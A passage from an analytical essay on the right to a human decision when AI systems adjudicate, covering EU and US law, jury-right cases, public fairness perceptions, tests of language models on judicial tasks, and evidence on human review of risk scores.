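- A person can opt out of the automated system and have a human decide from the start.
- The system can advise an official, who may override it.
- The system can decide first, and a human rehears the case if the person asks.

According to *The right to human decision*, the African Union, China, the European Union and the United States are among those that have endorsed some version of the right. Some of these endorsements are weak. The American one appeared in a non-binding 2022 White House blueprint that offered a human alternative only "where appropriate", as The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* notes. It is also becoming harder to tell which decisions are human. If an official signs a finding that a machine drafted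 from evidence a machine selected, the decision could reasonably be called human or not. Huq argues that people are always involved somewhere, since they design the system and choose its data, so the dispute is really about when they step in.

### Arguments about the right

Huq rejects four grounds for a general right to a human decision: accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons, machines' lack of reasoned and individual consideration, and wider harm to society. Accuracy is the easiest to test, and machines are sometimes more accurate. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave in to public pressure and stopped using a machine-learning tool that located defective water pipes. The people who then chose where to dig found far fewer defective pipes.

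One of his own examples supports the opposite view. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she lost her chance of federal housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only because one official looked into it.

Huq would give people like Taylor a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision", which would also protect due process, privacy and equal treatment. A system is well calibrated if, for example, about 10 per cent of the people to whom it assigns a 10 per cent risk of reoffending go on to reoffend. But calibration describes a system's record over many cases, so a well-calibrated system can still be wrong about Taylor, who needs someone to correct her file.

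Calibration is also hard to check for fact-finding, because usually nobody learns later whether a disputed witness lied. With predictions of rearrest, researchers can at least compare the prediction with what happened, if imperfectly. Huq largely avoids this problem by limiting his argument to high-volume decisions with plenty of past data, which he thinks excludes most matters that now go to trial. He would also keep machines away from morally charged judgments, presumably including whether Ralph Blakely acted with "deliberate cruelty."

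Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process. This right would supplement the audits, impact assessments and other system-wide measures that most American proposals relied on at the time. They looked at procedures that already handle large numbers of disputes, including the one for challenging a credit card charge. Their approach would help Taylor more than Huq's would, at least if she found out about the error and had the time to pursue it.

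More recent objections to AI judges would apply even if the machine made no mistakes. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that even a system that accurately predicts what a good judge would decide reaches its predictions through correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. *What is it like to be a Judge* objects that a judge remains the same accountable person over time, whereas a developer may retrain or replace a model before the appeal.

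Both objections are sensible reasons to prefer a judge to a machine, but they weaken any argument for human decision-makers that relies on the jury's prestige. If decision-makers must give their true reasons and remain available to answer for them, juries don't qualify either. Jurors don't normally explain their verdict, their role ends once they give it, and they can't be questioned about their reasoning on appeal. The better argument for juries is that they give ordinary people some control over punishment, which a right to a human official does not provide.

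### What the law requires

The best-known human decision right is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018. It gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation covers companies and some public bodies, but not criminal investigations. Article 22 allows exceptions when the person consents, when a contract requires an automated decision, or when a statute authorises one. A company that relies on consent or a contract must still offer human intervention and a chance to contest the result.

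The word "solely" gives companies a reason to have a clerk approve whatever the computer produces. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to do business with someone. In February 2025 it held that a customer whom a phone company had turned down after an automated credit check was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data. Neither ruling settles how thorough a human review must be. Tech Policy Press' *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* argues that the law offers no way to judge the quality of that review.

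The EU's AI Act handles this by imposing duties on those who build and use AI systems. It treats as high-risk the systems that help courts research facts and law or apply the law to facts. According to *Better together*, Article 14 requires that human overseers be able to understand such a system's output and respond to anomalies. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027. The Act's preamble says that final decisions in court must remain human, but Article 14 gives a litigant no right to a rehearing.

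American law is patchier. In September 2026 California banned employers from leaving the decision to fire someone to AI alone. In criminal cases the leading decision is still *State v. Loomis* (2016), which predates today's language models. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison after considering, among other things, a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rated him a high risk. Loomis objected that he could not challenge the score because the company kept its method secret. A New York public defender wrote in Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) that she regularly saw defendants denied information because it was a trade secret.

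The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It held that a risk score may not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can safely stay in the community, and required written warnings about the tool's limits. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. *Loomis* leaves defendants in much the same position as the advisory guidelines do. The judge must decide and may not treat the number as binding, but it can still influence the decision, and it is hard to tell how much.

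### One AI penalty under four arrangements

Suppose a federal agency uses an AI system to check employers' wage records. The system concludes that a bakery faked its timesheets and sets a $40,000 penalty. The owner says her time clock was faulty. The jury cases suggest four ways to treat the system's conclusion.

| Arrangement | Closest model | When the bakery owes $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Binding finding | The SEC's old hearings | At once, unless an appeals court intervenes |
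| Advisory finding | The guidelines after *Booker* | When an official adopts the finding |
| Non-binding order | The FCC's procedure | After a de novo trial, or if she chooses to pay |
| Waiver | Plea agreements | When the system decides, because she agreed to it |

If the finding is binding, an appeals court will ask only whether a reasonable person could have reached it, which is an odd test for a machine's conclusion. The owner could therefore lose a close case even with a human judge hearing the appeal. Faking timesheets resembles fraud, so *Jarkesy* would probably forbid this arrangement, whether a machine or a human official made the finding.

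Making the AI's finding advisory gives an official formal authority over the decision, but how much the owner gains depends on how carefully the official reviews the finding. This goes a step beyond *Booker*, which made the sentencing range advisory but not the judge's findings of fact. If the penalty requires a jury, an official's approval would not make it lawful, however careful the review.

In principle, the non-binding order offers the owner the most protection, because the government must prove its case to a jury that gives the machine's conclusion no weight. But an AI system could make such orders very cheap to issue. Suppose the agency issues 10,000 and the government can afford to sue over 100. If the owner is ordered to pay $40,000, a trial would cost her $30,000 and she has an even chance of winning, then being sued costs her $50,000 on average. With a 1 per cent chance of being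 sued, refusing to pay costs her about $500 on average, so she will refuse if she understands this. The agency would collect mainly from people who did not know their rights and were frightened by an official-looking order, so the order's wording about payment would matter a great deal. Justice Thomas had a similar concern about the FCC's orders to AT&T and Verizon.

The agency might offer to reduce the penalty to $25,000 if the owner agrees to a waiver that lets the system's decision stand. She may reasonably prefer that to years of uncertainty. The waiver is worse for her if the agency demands it before the dispute, perhaps as a condition of a licence she needs to work.

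Arbitration clauses, which send disputes to a private decision-maker, already give businesses a route to AI adjudication. *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, 2025) advertises an AI arbitrator that its sellers say performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to $10,000. The American Arbitration Association has also developed an AI platform. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues against letting contracts replace human adjudication in this way, because vulnerable people should not be induced to give up basic rights even if they might be better off. That would also rule out some bargains people would be glad to make, such as accepting an AI's quick decision about a $300 refund.

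### Where the jury cases give little help

A human judge had carefully decided Ralph Blakely's sentence, but the Supreme Court threw it out because the facts were for a jury to decide. The defendants in this line of cases objected to decisions by judges and agency officials, the same people who would normally replace an AI system under a human decision right. On Justice Scalia's reasoning, replacing the system with one government employee would not solve the main problem.

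The jury right also gives little protection in the kinds of cases where automation is most tempting. Huq's list of decisions suitable for machines includes welfare claims, which are numerous and leave plenty of data. Immigration cases are also numerous. Both fall within the public rights exception, as the Congressional Research Service notes, so a claimant generally has to rely on due process instead of a jury. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state could not cut off someone's welfare payments without first providing a hearing before an impartial decision-maker. The justices had human officials in mind and had no reason to say whether an impartial machine would meet that requirement.

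The jury cases apply even less to private decisions, because the Constitution mostly restrains government. A worker fired by software, or a borrower rejected by it, needs a statute such as California's or a rule like Article 22.

Finding a fact also differs from making a prediction, and Loomis's score only estimated what he might do later. The *Apprendi* rule could apply to a prediction if a statute made a longer maximum sentence depend on it, but judges have usually considered risk when choosing a sentence within the range that the conviction already allowed.

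### Whether people think AI judges are fair

Another reason to keep humans in charge is that people may not accept a machine's decision as fair. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) tested this in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* with three stories about a man who loses his case. He wants a refund for a $2,500 camera in the first, wants bail in the second, and faces 5 to 15 years for manslaughter in the third. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision-maker had reached the result. They described both the humans and the algorithms as highly competent.

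Participants rated the human proceedings as fairer. Ratings rose when Smith had a hearing and when people could follow the decision. The hearing helped even when Smith spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. An algorithm that offered a hearing and an understandable decision could be rated as fair as a human who didn't. The preference for humans seemed to come mostly from a belief that they were more accurate and thorough, and less from whether Smith had a chance to speak or the judge understood him. If so, the preference may weaken as people see evidence about how accurate the systems are.

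A later pair of experiments added a human who reviews an algorithm's recommendation and has the final say. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested 7,651 people and found that this removed the gap in perceived fairness, even when the human barely looked at the case. The gap closed fully among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. In a smaller experiment with 264 people, *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026), participants also rated a joint human and AI decision about as fair as a human one.

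These results are encouraging for officials who want the public to accept automation, but worrying for anyone who wants human review to be meaningful. Chen, Hermstrüwer and their colleagues call the danger "human-washing", where nominal oversight makes a flawed process look legitimate. If a signature is enough to satisfy the public, there will be little political pressure to improve the review behind it. However, the participants were judging a stranger's case, and might have examined a brief review more closely if their own liberty had depended on it.

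### Tests of language models on judicial work

Judges have begun using AI tools too. In a 2026 survey reported in Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*, about a third of the federal judges who responded allowed or encouraged AI in their chambers, while 20 per cent formally prohibited it. The researchers did not think AI was yet a routine part of how most judges decide cases.

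In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 federal judges. The experiment simulated an appeal in a war crimes case, varying how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges but precedent did not, while GPT-4o, like law students before it, was influenced only by precedent. Posner and Saran could not prompt it to behave like the judges.

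Whether a machine's adherence to the rules counts for or against it depends partly on what one wants from a judge. *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (Norton and Rapoport, 2025) reports that Posner and Saran see judges' willingness to depart from the rules as a strength. A defendant's view would probably depend on how likeable he is, since a sympathetic defendant who could choose should ask for a human judge and an unsympathetic one should ask for the machine.

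In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner described a further test, on which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. Human judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes made mistakes, while the AI models applied the rules correctly every time. Posner still doubted that AI would replace judges, partly because the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer. For close calls, he wanted "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it".

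Models did much worse when researchers gave several of them the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that, on average, 72 per cent of their factual content was correct, but less than 40 per cent of their legal reasoning was. The human examiners warned that one model's work looked legitimate until they read it carefully, which is a serious problem for any arrangement that relies on a quick human check. Models have improved considerably since 2025, so the scores are probably out of date, but better writing could make the remaining errors harder to notice.

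*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average. The researchers suggest that well-prompted models can therefore be more accurate than judges.

The consistency is useful, since a defendant's federal sentence depends more than it should on which judge he gets. The claim about accuracy is much weaker. Suppose three judges impose 4, 8 and 12 years. Their average is 8, and their sentences differ from it by about 2.7 years on average. A program that always gives 7 years would differ from it by only 1, even though it uses no facts from the case. If all three judges are too harsh, a model that matches their average will be too harsh as well.

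In all these tests, the models were given facts that were already established. No model had to hear two witnesses contradict each other and decide who was telling the truth, the task at issue in the jury cases.

### Whether human reviewers correct the machine

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) surveys the best evidence on human review, which comes from risk scores in criminal courts. It describes the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges received a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a simple scoring tool for pretrial decisions, in only some of those cases. When they received it, they followed it 70 per cent of the time. Their error rates in predicting misconduct did not differ significantly between cases with the recommendation and cases without it.

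The 70 per cent figure may overstate how much judges relied on the tool, because they might have made many of the same decisions without it. The trial was also too small to detect a minor effect. If the two groups were about equal in size and misconduct occurred in roughly 30 per cent of cases, chance alone could produce a difference of about four percentage points.

Whether overriding an algorithm helps depends on the algorithm and the judge. In a simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that a good algorithm making bail decisions alone could cut either crime by up to 24.7 per cent or jailing by up to 41.9 per cent. Judges who override a tool like that will often make things worse. But an analysis of the field trial found that following the Public Safety Assessment alone would have produced needlessly harsh decisions more often than the judges did. Another study, of 62 judges, found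 that some beat the algorithm, apparently because they used details such as aggravating circumstances well. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although address did little to predict who would misbehave.

This suggests that Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* is too general in claiming that adding human review to an algorithm tends to create more mistakes. The claim fits the 62 judges less well than it fits a laboratory experiment by Green and Chen, in which people who saw an algorithm's advice predicted better than people who didn't, but still worse than the algorithm.

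Judges also do not seem to defer blindly to algorithms. In Virginia, where sentencing judges receive risk scores, the scores' influence declined over time. But a right to a human decision can also bring back unequal treatment. When Virginia judges departed from the recommendations, they were more lenient towards defendants who were married or had jobs, and gave Black defendants longer sentences than the tool's advice implied.

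These judges had a defendant's case in front of them and considered a prediction alongside it. A reviewer who mainly approves finished decisions is in a weaker position. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses Nevada's plan for unemployment benefit appeals, in which an AI tool reads the hearing transcript and the documents and recommends a ruling. The state hoped to cut the time for each ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee signs the ruling if he agrees; otherwise he revises it and the department investigates the discrepancy. The investigation may well catch faults in the software, but it also gives a busy referee a reason to sign rather than revise.
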